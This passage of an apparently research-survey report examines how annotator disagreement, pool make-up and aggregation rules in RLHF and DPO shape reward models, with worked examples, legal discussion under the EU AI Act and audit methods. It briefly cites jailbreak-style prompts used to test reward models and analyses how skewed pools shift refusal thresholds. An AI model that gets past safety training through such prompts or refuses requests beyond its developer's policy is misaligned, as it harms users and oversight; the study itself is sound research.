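Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when people disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions she received. They proved that, if annotators compare all pairs of answers equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating each of the others.

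Suppose the company adds a third assessment, C, which mentions the gap neutrally. Sixty percent of annotators rank the assessments A, C, B, and 40% rank them C, B, A. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, so its Borda count is 0.6. C beats A 40% of the time and B every time, which averages to a Borda count of 0.7. C therefore gets the highest reward, although 60% of annotators prefer A to it. If the company had left out B, A would have gotten the highest reward.

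This may be a good outcome, since C is nobody's last choice. But it depends on including an assessment that nobody ranks first, and the company may not know that its choice of alternatives decided the result. Annotators who understood the rule could also exploit it. If the 60% falsely ranked C last, C's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

Borda count can also produce results that few people would defend. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from poorer families. If reading about it takes one point of benefit from each of the richer 80% and gives 20 points to each of the others, the average student gains 3.2 points. But answers that mention the grant lose 80% of the comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave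 it out.

The company could not solve this with better statistics on the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons cannot, in general, reveal which answer brings the greatest average benefit, because a comparison does not record how much the answer matters to the person making it. The ranking is correct if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer, but a grant that matters enormously to a few people breaks that condition. Asking people how strong each preference is would help, but it would also give more weight to whoever feels most strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

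### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues found a different problem in the reinforcement step, which remains even if the reward model is perfect. The trained model's odds are a multiple of the starting model's odds, so the starting model's bias carries over. If the starting model wrote B 99 times as often as A, then at β = 0.1 a model trained on the 60/40 pool in the table would still write B about four times as often, although most annotators preferred A. If the starting model never wrote A, no reward could make the trained model write it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one side's preference vanishes, preference collapse.

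Xiao and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating pairs of answers and comparing their probabilities. The starting models very often gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that length is part of the reason, because each extra word makes an exact text less probable. This weakens the result as evidence about opinions. Thousands of different texts can express the same view, so a model may assign one wording a very low probability and still express the view often.

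Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model's answers follow the reward model's proportions. It reduced the mismatch between the two, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But in the Llama-2-7B version with the lowest mismatch at β = 0.1, the average answer grew from 131 to 256 word pieces, and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose from 5.48 to 6.17.

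Matching proportions makes sense for a chatbot that suggests films. If the hiring assistant did the same, two candidates with identical careers would each have a 34% chance of a warning to the employer. The rate of warnings would reflect the pool accurately, but chance would decide which candidates received one.

### How much the average user can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked whether preference training at least serves people well on average. They measured this by

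distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit under the trained model

and looked for the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. RLHF, as they put it, fits a reward to a "mythical" user who best explains everybody's choices, and real users may gain little from a model that suits this person.

The result depends on how consistently people choose what benefits them more. Let k stand for that consistency, so that someone who would get the full benefit from one answer and none from the other picks the better one with probability σ(k). If each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

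(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

At k = 5, people make the right choice in such clear cases 99.3% of the time. The bound is about 2.5, which means that in the worst case the model delivers about 40% of the possible benefit. The bound rises with k because very consistent choices reveal less about how strong a preference is.

Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning from human feedback reaches this bound. This method looks for the mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. When k is large, RLHF and DPO do about half as well or worse, even with no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. With such a limit, their worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with k.

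But a result that is good on average can still leave a minority badly off. In the example with three assessments, A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so Nash learning with no such limit would always produce A. The 40% who rank A last would be worse off than under Borda count, where C won.

### Which remedies could be "appropriate measures"

Article 10(2)(g) does not specify which measures are "appropriate". It also covers only the kinds of bias listed in point (f), so it may apply if the outvoted annotators are deaf and object to remarks about "communication", but not if they only wanted shorter assessments. Several of the methods below change the training procedure but not the data. Point (g) does not seem to rule that out, but it is in a list of data governance practices, so an inspector may also want to see what the company did about the data.

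#### Keeping the distribution of labels

The simplest measure is to have several people label each pair and store every choice. The company can then train on q, the share who chose A:

loss = −q · log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − q) · log σ(r(B) − r(A))

This only undoes the damage from majority voting. Averaged over the pool, the loss is the same as when training on each person's choice separately, so the reward gap in the 70/30 example is still 0.66. The main benefit is that the company can find and read the pairs on which its annotators split. The drawback is that it covers fewer pairs, since 30,000 judgments can label 30,000 pairs once or 6,000 pairs five times.

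Siththaranjan and colleagues changed the reward model as well. In their distributional preference learning, it gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the loss for a pair is

loss = −log Φ((μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range marks an answer that people are likely to disagree about.

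The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, in which workers judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They didn't tell the reward model which was which. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined, so the method did detect the conflict. They then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises divisive answers. On prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 32% of the time without this cautious scoring and 13% of the time with it. With cautious scoring, its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower than the ordinary model's.

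The company could use this method without knowing anything about its annotators, which is a considerable advantage under data protection law. But a wide range does not show who disagreed or why. Cautious scoring also gives something like a veto to any small group that strongly dislikes an answer, whether its reason is good or bad. The experiment separated two sets of instructions, and the difference between them may be easier to detect than a difference between groups of people.

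#### Juries

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide explicitly whose judgment counts. The software learns to predict how each annotator would label a new text. The developer then specifies a jury, for example 12 people of whom six are women. The software draws annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with other draws and reports the median of the juries' averages.

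One model predicts how each annotator would rate a comment's toxicity. It was trained on 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators. Its predictions were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning about individuals.

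Eighteen online moderators then composed their own juries, which had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the data set would have supplied. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments, though this does not show that the new verdicts were better.

A jury's makeup can also vary with the case. When an application contains a career gap, the recruitment company could reserve half the seats for people who have been out of work, without collecting new rankings. Someone would have to decide how to allocate the seats. The company would also need to store each annotator's identity and traits alongside their choices, and collect enough choices from each person to predict the rest. In the 2022 data, everyone had rated at least 20 comments.

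#### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, a single reward model must fit a group less well the smaller the group is and the more its preferences differ from those of other groups. They illustrated this with two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, which is worse than chance, while accuracy for the first rose from 67% to 72%.

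Their alternative starts by sorting annotators into groups. The software assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best explains their choices, retrains the models on their new members, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. This requires a record of which choices came from the same person, but not that person's age or sex. The software then trains the language model in steps, each aiming to raise the reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest.

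In one test, the language model trained this way beat its original version in 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A model trained on a single reward from the ten-to-one data won 55% and 45%. GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the comparisons, and each win rate came from only 50 prompts. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences after training that needs less computation, also says that max-min training has notable practical limitations.

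I see two further problems in principle. Rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula have no fixed zero, so comparing scores between groups requires a common scale, which the rankings do not provide. The method also ignores the size of each group. If two groups want opposite things and each counts as satisfied when it gets its preferred assessment, the fairest mix by this standard is half A and half B, whether the second group makes up 30% of applicants or 3%. The method works best where one answer can please everybody. In another of the experiments, most simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and the rest preferred short ones, and the trained model learned to write short, positive reviews.

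Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, built a similar aim into DPO. The developer states which group each comparison came from, and training minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over models: max over groups g of loss(g)

The algorithm gives each group a weight and keeps raising the weights of groups whose choices the model predicts badly. Unlike the census weights discussed earlier, these weights change during training and don't depend on a group's share of the population. On survey data about opinions in different countries, the method improved results for the worst-performing groups. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they describe a compromise between the average and the worst case.

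A group's loss can also be high because its members answer carelessly. The lowest loss that training can reach is 0.33 for a group whose members choose one answer nine times in ten, and 0.69 for a group whose members click at random. The algorithm would keep increasing the careless group's weight, so the company should check the quality of each group's answers first.

#### Separate rewards for groups or individuals

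If one model cannot please everyone, a developer can train it to answer different people differently. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should do this because no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values. It also points out that disadvantages accumulate across preferences. If 70% of users share the majority's taste in each of formality, detail and style, and these tastes are unrelated, only 34% are in the majority on all three.

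Liu and colleagues describe two statistical approaches. The first gives each annotator a reliability parameter that multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. This suits careless annotators, but it cannot distinguish carelessness from dissent. In the 70/30 example, it would treat the 30% as people who keep getting the answer wrong. The second calculates a separate reward for each kind of person, using recorded information about them. Liu and colleagues note that statistics alone cannot determine whether a developer should estimate the benefit to the average person, a group, an individual, or some cautious combination of these.

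Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to offer guarantees for groups that the developer names in advance and that may overlap. Their method matches the best possible worst-case distortion for every group at once, with one comparison per person. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning, so it received about 93% of the benefit of its best fixed mix of coffees instead of 78%. Both distortions are far below the worst cases in the theory. The precision for a group still depends on how many of its members take part.

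The system must also know who belongs to which group, both in training and in use. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) relaxes the training requirement by learning a few shared directions in which preferences differ, without knowing annotators' identities. It deals with control tasks, such as those for robots, not language models.

The second requirement is a serious obstacle for the hiring assistant. Its user is a recruiter, so if it adapted to its user, it would give a recruiter who distrusts career gaps the warnings about them that he likes. If it adapted to the candidate instead, it would have to treat applicants differently according to sex, disability or origin, which discrimination law exists to prevent. Personalisation works better for a chatbot whose user is also the person affected.

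### Disagreement that ought to be settled

All these methods can preserve too much disagreement. If annotators split 60 to 40 over whether a candidate holds a forklift licence, an assistant that calls her licensed 60% of the time is wrong. A company also should not preserve a preference that it cannot lawfully act on. If 30% of annotators mark deaf candidates down, max-min training would treat those annotators as a neglected group and move the model towards their preference.

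Someone who favours these methods can accept both examples. The complaint against averaging is that it settles every disagreement in the same way, whether over a fact, a prejudice or a reasonable difference in values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that when several interpretations are valid, the way a developer combines them determines which ones the system can still learn from. The company can correct factual errors and exclude unlawful preferences before it combines the rankings, and keep the disagreement that remains. Coyne's proposal to collect different kinds of judgment separately would make this easier.

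The reply leaves the company with a hard decision, because people also disagree about whether a question is one of fact or of values. A recruiter may treat a career gap as factual evidence about reliability, while an applicant who spent those years caring for a parent may regard a warning about the gap as unfair. Coyne leaves open how developers should weigh conflicting values, and he points out that no rule for combining judgments can make up for poor selection of annotators or poor instructions. If the company has stored each annotator's choices, it can at least change the rule and retrain, but if it kept only the majority's labels, it would have to pay for the rankings again.

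## How a skewed pool changes a model's values and refusals

The most direct way to test whether a pool's make-up changes a model's behaviour is to train copies of one model on different people's ratings and compare them. Most of the evidence is weaker because it comes from finished models, whose developers changed the annotators, the worked examples and the instructions at once.

### Training the same models on different groups' ratings

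In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in an experiment with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings in total. On average, three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed in about 85% of cases.

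Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages compare odds, which makes the gaps look larger than they are. If women rated a reply toxic half the time (odds of 1 to 1), men would do so about 45% of the time (odds of 0.82 to 1). Similarly, if White participants rated a reply emotionally aware half the time, Black participants would do so about 59% of the time. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales.

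Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings for both groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the copies' replies from 0 to 1.

| Whose ratings trained the model | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
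| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant. They are good causal evidence that the choice of raters can change what a model writes, at least where the groups' ratings differ. The researchers chose these comparisons because the groups had already disagreed on those scales. The effects did not extend to other scales, as a model trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ in emotional awareness from one trained on men's.

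The effects are also small. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the women's and men's models. Keeping only the majority's rating of each reply, instead of all the ratings, left toxicity 0.084 higher. Real pools are less skewed than all-women or all-men ones. If the effect grows in proportion to the skew, a pool with 70% men instead of 50% would raise toxicity by 0.007. But a company could not assume the effect is proportional, because the reinforcement step can exaggerate small majorities, as the earlier calculation of outvoting showed.

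The differences in emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Black participants rated the replies higher than White participants did, yet the models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower. Ratings from people who are more easily satisfied may do less to improve a model. But GPT-4o-mini's scores may also be closer to White participants' judgments of emotional awareness, in which case Black users might not find these models any worse. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores about 85% of the time on 50 replies, but that doesn't show whose standard the scores reflect. Asking Black and White participants to rate the finished models would have helped. The sample was also small for this comparison, because 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

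The replies in the experiment gave people plenty to disagree about, because a model without safety training wrote them, some under instructions to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. The answers in ordinary preference data vary less. In the Meta experiment described earlier, even a unanimous pool barely changed the trained models because the answers were so similar. A skewed pool can therefore have much less effect than its opinions would suggest, and a company that makes its answers more varied may also give the people who rank them more influence.

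### The opinions of finished models

Before these experiments, researchers mostly compared finished models with opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 demographic groups:

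match = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

The distance is how far, on average, answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group picks "a great deal" and the model always picks the next option on a four-point scale, the distance is 1 and the match is 0.67.

Models trained on human feedback leaned more toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans than models without that training did. OpenAI's davinci, trained only on internet text, matched liberals (0.774) and very conservative people (0.772) almost equally. text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, matched both groups less well, but the drop was much larger for very conservative people (to 0.661) than for liberals (to 0.721). It also tended to give one answer nearly all the probability, such as over 99% approval of Joe Biden, which no large group of Americans would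 do. On religion, however, text-davinci-003 was fairly conservative.

The comparison shows that the models' opinions changed along with feedback training, but not which part of the process changed them. The annotators may have contributed, since most of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey had a degree. But few of them were American, and the survey's published results don't show that they held the views of liberal Americans. OpenAI's instructions and screening could also have played a part.

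Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested models between the stages of training. In one test, a model had to name the secret word in a guessing game after reading a conversation between players who spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before any chat training, the models scored about equally badly on all three dialects, with roughly 5% to 8% correct. Afterwards they did better on all three, but the gap between dialects grew from about one percentage point to as much as 17.

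Most of the accuracy gap between varieties of English appeared before any ranking took place. When one model based on Mistral learned from worked examples, its accuracy rose by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian English and 15 for Indian English. Training on preferences then changed the results much less. A company that replaced its annotators to close such a gap would probably be changing the wrong stage of training.

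Ryan and colleagues also compared models' answers with polls from seven countries. Training made the models' opinions more similar to Americans' opinions, relative to their similarity to opinions in Jordan, China and Nigeria. For three of the four chat models, GPT-4 had supplied the preferences instead of people. An American lean can therefore grow even when no human annotators rank the answers, although GPT-4 had learned partly from people's rankings.

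### Which annotators models agree with

People and models can also be compared in content moderation, where both can label the same posts. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models from the Llama and Qwen families on four data sets of abusive language. The models were less certain about posts on which people disagreed. But the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they made "ghost predictions", the paper's term for labels that no human annotator had chosen.

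To find out which people the models resemble, the researchers scored the mismatch between each annotator's labels and the model's predictions. They used the spread of those scores as the annotator's profile. They then built a profile for the model from its ghost predictions and identified the quarter of annotators whose profiles were closest to it. If background made no difference, about 25% of every group would be in that quarter. With model profiles from three of the data sets, the lowest share among the ten groups was 21–22%, for men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, and the highest was 28–29%, for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

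I find this pattern much less convincing than Lai and colleagues do. They consider it robust because it hardly varied between models, but all the group comparisons use the same annotators, so they cannot confirm each other as separate samples would. There were 169 young men from Sub-Saharan Africa, few enough that chance alone could easily move the figure by six points. When the researchers built the models' profiles from the data set that these annotators had labelled, the figure ranged from 13% to 27%, and for one model the group was the second closest of the ten. A close profile also may not mean agreement, since the model's profile comes only from cases in which it agreed with nobody.

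These young men were the largest group in the pool, but the pool labelled the posts used to test the models and had no part in training them. The data therefore do not support Lai and colleagues' conclusion that recruiting more annotators from a group is not enough to bring models closer to it. The researchers suspect that the models' original training text contained too few Sub-Saharan African perspectives, but they did not test this.

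By contrast, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) concludes that models may not favour or neglect particular groups to a large degree. How much the annotators disagreed about an item predicted a model's agreement with them far better than their gender, race or education did. Within one data set, different models tended to agree with the same demographic groups, but those groups differed between data sets. A company that has checked one data set should therefore not assume that it knows which groups its model neglects elsewhere.

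### How harm ratings become refusals

A model may learn to refuse by imitating refusals that people wrote as examples, or from annotators ranking a refusal above an answer that complies. The developer may also train a separate filter on people's harm ratings and block any request that scores above a cutoff. The annotator pool can affect refusals in all three cases, but a company can trace the effect more easily in the last two.

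Take the case in which annotators compare a refusal with a helpful answer. If a share q of them prefers the refusal, and the starting model refuses half the time, the formulas from the earlier sections give

odds of refusing = (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, the trained model switches from nearly always helping to nearly always refusing within a narrow range around q = 50%, so its threshold for refusing is effectively the level of harm at which half of the pool would refuse.

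In this invented example, requests range in severity from 0 to 100, and each annotator prefers a refusal above a personal limit. Women's limits average 48 and men's 52, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group.

| Severity of the request | Annotators who prefer refusing: balanced pool | All-male pool | Model refuses: balanced pool | All-male pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40% | 36% | 2% | under 1% |
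| 51 | 52% | 48% | 69% | 31% |
| 55 | 60% | 56% | 98% | 92% |

The same four-point skew in the pool more than halves refusals of one request but hardly changes refusals of requests a few points away. A company that tests its model only on plainly dangerous and plainly harmless requests would miss the change.

If a pool of annotators is slightly too lenient on everything, a developer can compensate by lowering the filter's cutoff. This doesn't work if the pool is lenient about jokes on religion but strict about swearing, because a lower cutoff would block even more swearing. Developers sometimes give this work to very few people. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), a content-safety project, used an average of twelve annotators at any one time over three months. All of them had extensive training and had volunteered for work that could expose them to toxic content. Relying on volunteers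 may favour people who tolerate more of such content.

Refusals could differ between dialects for a similar reason. In the second study by Sap and colleagues, conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive than liberal annotators did. A filter trained mainly on the conservative annotators' ratings might block a harmless request because the user wrote it in that dialect. But the gap that Ryan and colleagues measured suggests that a model may also misread a request because it understands the dialect poorly. Refusal rates alone are not enough to distinguish these two causes.

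The annotators are a less obvious cause when refusals depend on who the user claims to be. If a model declines a question about contraception more often when the user says she is Muslim, annotators could have taught it this only if enough of the requests they saw mentioned religion. Otherwise the model must have learned this from its pretraining text, the worked examples or the developer's policy.

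None of this demonstrates that a skewed pool changes what a model refuses. Ali and colleagues measured toxicity and emotional awareness, not refusals. Santurkar and colleagues recorded how often models chose "refused" on survey questions, which is different from declining a dangerous request, and did not link that rate to the people who had trained the models. The claim is therefore an inference from two findings, that groups rate harm differently and that fine-tuning can pass on differences in ratings. A direct test would repeat the design of Ali and colleagues but measure refusals, using requests that differ only in topic, dialect or stated identity.

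### Values already in the model

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, and it may keep some of that model's biases however carefully a company chooses its annotators. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for this in ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

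Reward models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", while those based on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

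Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. This reverses the experiment by Ali and colleagues, because it holds the human judgments fixed and varies the model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the reward models narrowed early in training, then stopped about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely close the gap. With Alibaba's Qwen as a third starting point, a gap remained even after 100,000.

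This is causal evidence that the starting model affects a reward model's values, but the word "pretraining" in the title needs qualifying. The researchers started from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already trained to follow instructions, so the gap might have come from those companies' annotators. To check, they examined earlier versions trained only on raw text and found the same contrast in the words' probabilities, so the original text, or something else about the first stage of training, is the likelier source.

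The recruitment company's 30,000 comparisons are well below 100,000. If it trains a reward model on them, some of what looks like its annotators' taste may come from the starting model. It is hard to say how much, because single-word answers about the greatest thing ever are very different from assessments of warehouse workers, and it might take fewer comparisons to override the starting model on one narrow subject.

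### Political lean without political annotators

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on pairs of answers, one true and one false. The four data sets covered scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and very simple statements about the world. In principle, an annotator's politics should not affect which answer is right. The researchers then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

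In 11 of 12 combinations of model size and data set, left-leaning statements scored higher on average than right-leaning ones. The lean was usually stronger in larger models. It was clearest on labour unions and renewable energy, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was political content in the training data, which made up about 2% of one data set and less than 1% of the others. They removed what they found before training. The second was that true statements and left-leaning ones share a style, which they tested with a very simple model that could learn only from short sequences of words. A shared style might explain the result for the simple statements, which other language models had written, but not for the other three data sets. The cause is still unknown. It could be associations from the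 original text, or it could be the test itself, because GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more like textbook facts.

Fulay and colleagues also found a left lean in three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. That lean alone is poor evidence that the annotators were left-wing, because the experiment showed that a similar lean can appear when people's political preferences play no part in the training data. The annotators' politics could still have contributed, alongside whatever caused the lean in the experiment.

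### Instructions and AI feedback

Annotators who follow instructions pass on the developer's views as well as their own. If the recruitment company tells its annotators to prefer assessments that leave out career breaks, recruiters and applicants should produce much the same rankings, and the assistant will reflect the company's policy whichever group does the ranking. The effect of a stated criterion can be clearly visible in the rankings, as when Siththaranjan and colleagues detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's data.

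Ryan and colleagues found that the reward model for Starling, a chat model, scored answers higher when the speaker said they came from an English-speaking Western country and lower when they named a country in the Middle East or Africa. On 554 opinionated questions about countries, which the researchers took from Reddit, it rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States on average. Perhaps nobody intended this, but outsiders usually can't tell, because developers seldom publish instructions that would settle such questions. A company can test the effect of its own instructions by giving the same annotators two versions and comparing the rankings.

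GPT-4, rather than a human pool, supplied the preferences behind the Starling reward model. The reward model's bias did not seem to carry over to the language model trained with it, possibly because few training prompts called for judging countries, so the skewed scores had little effect. A bias in a reward model is therefore a reason to test the finished model, but it does not prove that users will encounter the bias.

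### Separating the annotators from the other causes

To attribute a skew to its annotators, a company has to vary the annotators and the starting model separately. Suppose the recruitment company has recruiters and applicants rank the same pairs of assessments under the same instructions. It then trains four reward models, one for each combination of the two sets of rankings and two starting models. The invented figures below show how much higher, on average, each reward model scores the assessment without a career-break warning than the one with it.

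| | Recruiters' rankings | Applicants' rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model 1 | −0.30 | +0.35 |
| Starting model 2 | +0.05 | +0.65 |

Changing the pool (reading across) moves the score by about 0.6, and changing the starting model (reading down) moves it by about 0.3. If the company had trained only the second model, it would have misjudged its recruiters, because that model's inherited leaning hides their preference for the warning. The company should also repeat the training with random halves of each pool, because two groups of 20 people will differ somewhat by chance.

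The legal duty that applies depends on the source of the skew. A skew in the recruiters' rankings falls under the bias examination in Article 10(2)(f), provided that it is likely to harm rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A skew that comes with the laboratory's model falls mainly under risk management in Article 9, unless authorities adopt the broad reading of "training data". The company could still use additional rankings to counteract a skew that came with the model, as the narrowing gap in the experiments by Christian and colleagues suggests.

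Outsiders cannot run this comparison on the leading commercial models. They would need the rankings, some information about who made them, and access to the model before preference training, and developers have published very little of this since 2022. The claim that annotators caused a political or cultural lean in those models therefore remains a hypothesis, even if the lean matches what people assume about the annotators.

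## Auditing preference data for demographic bias

Article 10(2)(f) requires a company to examine its rankings for bias but doesn't specify how, and no official guidance describes how to audit preference data. The six steps below combine methods that researchers have used on people's ratings and rankings. An inspector might not consider them sufficient, but a company that follows them can at least show what it looked for and what it found.

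Suppose the recruitment company trains its assistant on 30,000 comparisons made by 40 warehouse applicants, 12 women and 28 men. It also has all 40 rank the same extra 100 pairs of assessments. In 40 of these pairs, only one assessment warns the employer about a career break. In the other 60, one assessment is more detailed than the other. The figures are invented, and for simplicity the applicants split the same way on every pair of the same kind.

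| Annotators who prefer | Women (12) | Men (28) | Everyone (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, in each of 40 pairs | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| More detail, in each of 60 pairs | 10 | 23 | 33 |

### 1. Compare the pool with the reference population

Women make up 30% of the applicants in this example and 30% of the pool, so a count of people shows no problem. But the women in the pool made only 4,500 of the 30,000 comparisons (15%), half the expected number. The company should repeat the count for each kind of pair, because women could make a fair share of all comparisons and still see few applications with career breaks.

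### 2. Compare agreement within and between groups

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, extended Cohen's kappa to two groups of people who label the same items:

κₓ = 1 − (disagreement between the groups / disagreement expected by chance)

The company calculates the disagreement between the groups by matching every woman with every man, which gives 336 combinations, and counting the combinations in which the two people chose different assessments. There are 180 for each pair with a warning and 96 for each of the other pairs, or 38.6% on average. If the software decides at random which assessment appears on the left, two people who choose sides on unrelated pairs will disagree half the time. κₓ is therefore 1 − 0.386 / 0.5 = 0.23.

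A low κₓ may mean that women and men differ, or only that everybody disagrees with everybody. To tell these apart, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, use a ratio:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means that members of a group agree with outsiders as much as with each other. Agreement among women, corrected for chance in the same way, is 0.31, which gives them an index of 1.35. Agreement among men is 0.23, which gives them an index of 1.00. Men split almost evenly over the warnings, so they agree with each other no more than with women. A company that calculated the index only for men would conclude that sex made no difference.

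Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the index to the DICES ratings of chatbot safety. White men had the highest value, 1.26, largely because they marked conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. Asian women had the lowest, 0.54, which means they agreed more with outsiders than with each other. That label may cover several groups with different views. Each of these two groups had only nine members.

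Because the index is a ratio, it can also be high when both agreement scores are very low. In a second data set, on offensive posts, people over 50 from the region that the researchers call the Sinosphere had an index of 2.2, but their agreement was only 0.14 with each other and 0.06 with everyone else. A company should therefore report both agreement scores along with the index.

### 3. Separate the group from the individual and the item

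On the 40 pairs with a warning, women preferred the response without the warning in 360 of 480 rankings (75%) and men in 480 of 1,120 (43%). If the rankings were independent, the gap would be 13 times its standard error, too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

But they come from only 40 people. Suppose the same nine women and 12 men prefer no warning every time. To test whether sex matters, the company can shuffle the labels "woman" and "man" many times, keeping each person's answers together, as Prabhakaran and colleagues do. In about 6% of shuffles, the 12 people labeled "woman" would include at least nine who prefer no warning, so the company couldn't confidently rule out chance.

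Suppose instead that every woman prefers no warning in about 75% of pairs and every man in about 43%. Hardly any shuffle would then produce so large a gap, so the evidence would be very strong. The table is the same in both cases, so the company can tell them apart only if it knows which rankings came from the same person.

A mixed-effects model uses that information:

log-odds of preferring no warning = β₀ + β₁ · woman + u(annotator) + v(item)

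- β₀ is the men's typical leaning.
- β₁ is the average difference between women and men. It would be about 1.4 here if the annotators within each group were alike.
- u is how far one annotator departs from the rest of the group.
- v is how far one pair moves everybody's choice, for example because the career break lasted ten years.

The model estimates β₀ and β₁ as single numbers and treats u and v as draws from two bell curves, whose widths it also estimates. If u varies widely, β₁ becomes much less certain, because a few unusual women could account for the estimate. The two widths are also useful in themselves. When Ghafouri and colleagues modelled how inconsistently people rated harm in PluriHarms, the prompts' theme accounted for more of the variation than the annotator did.

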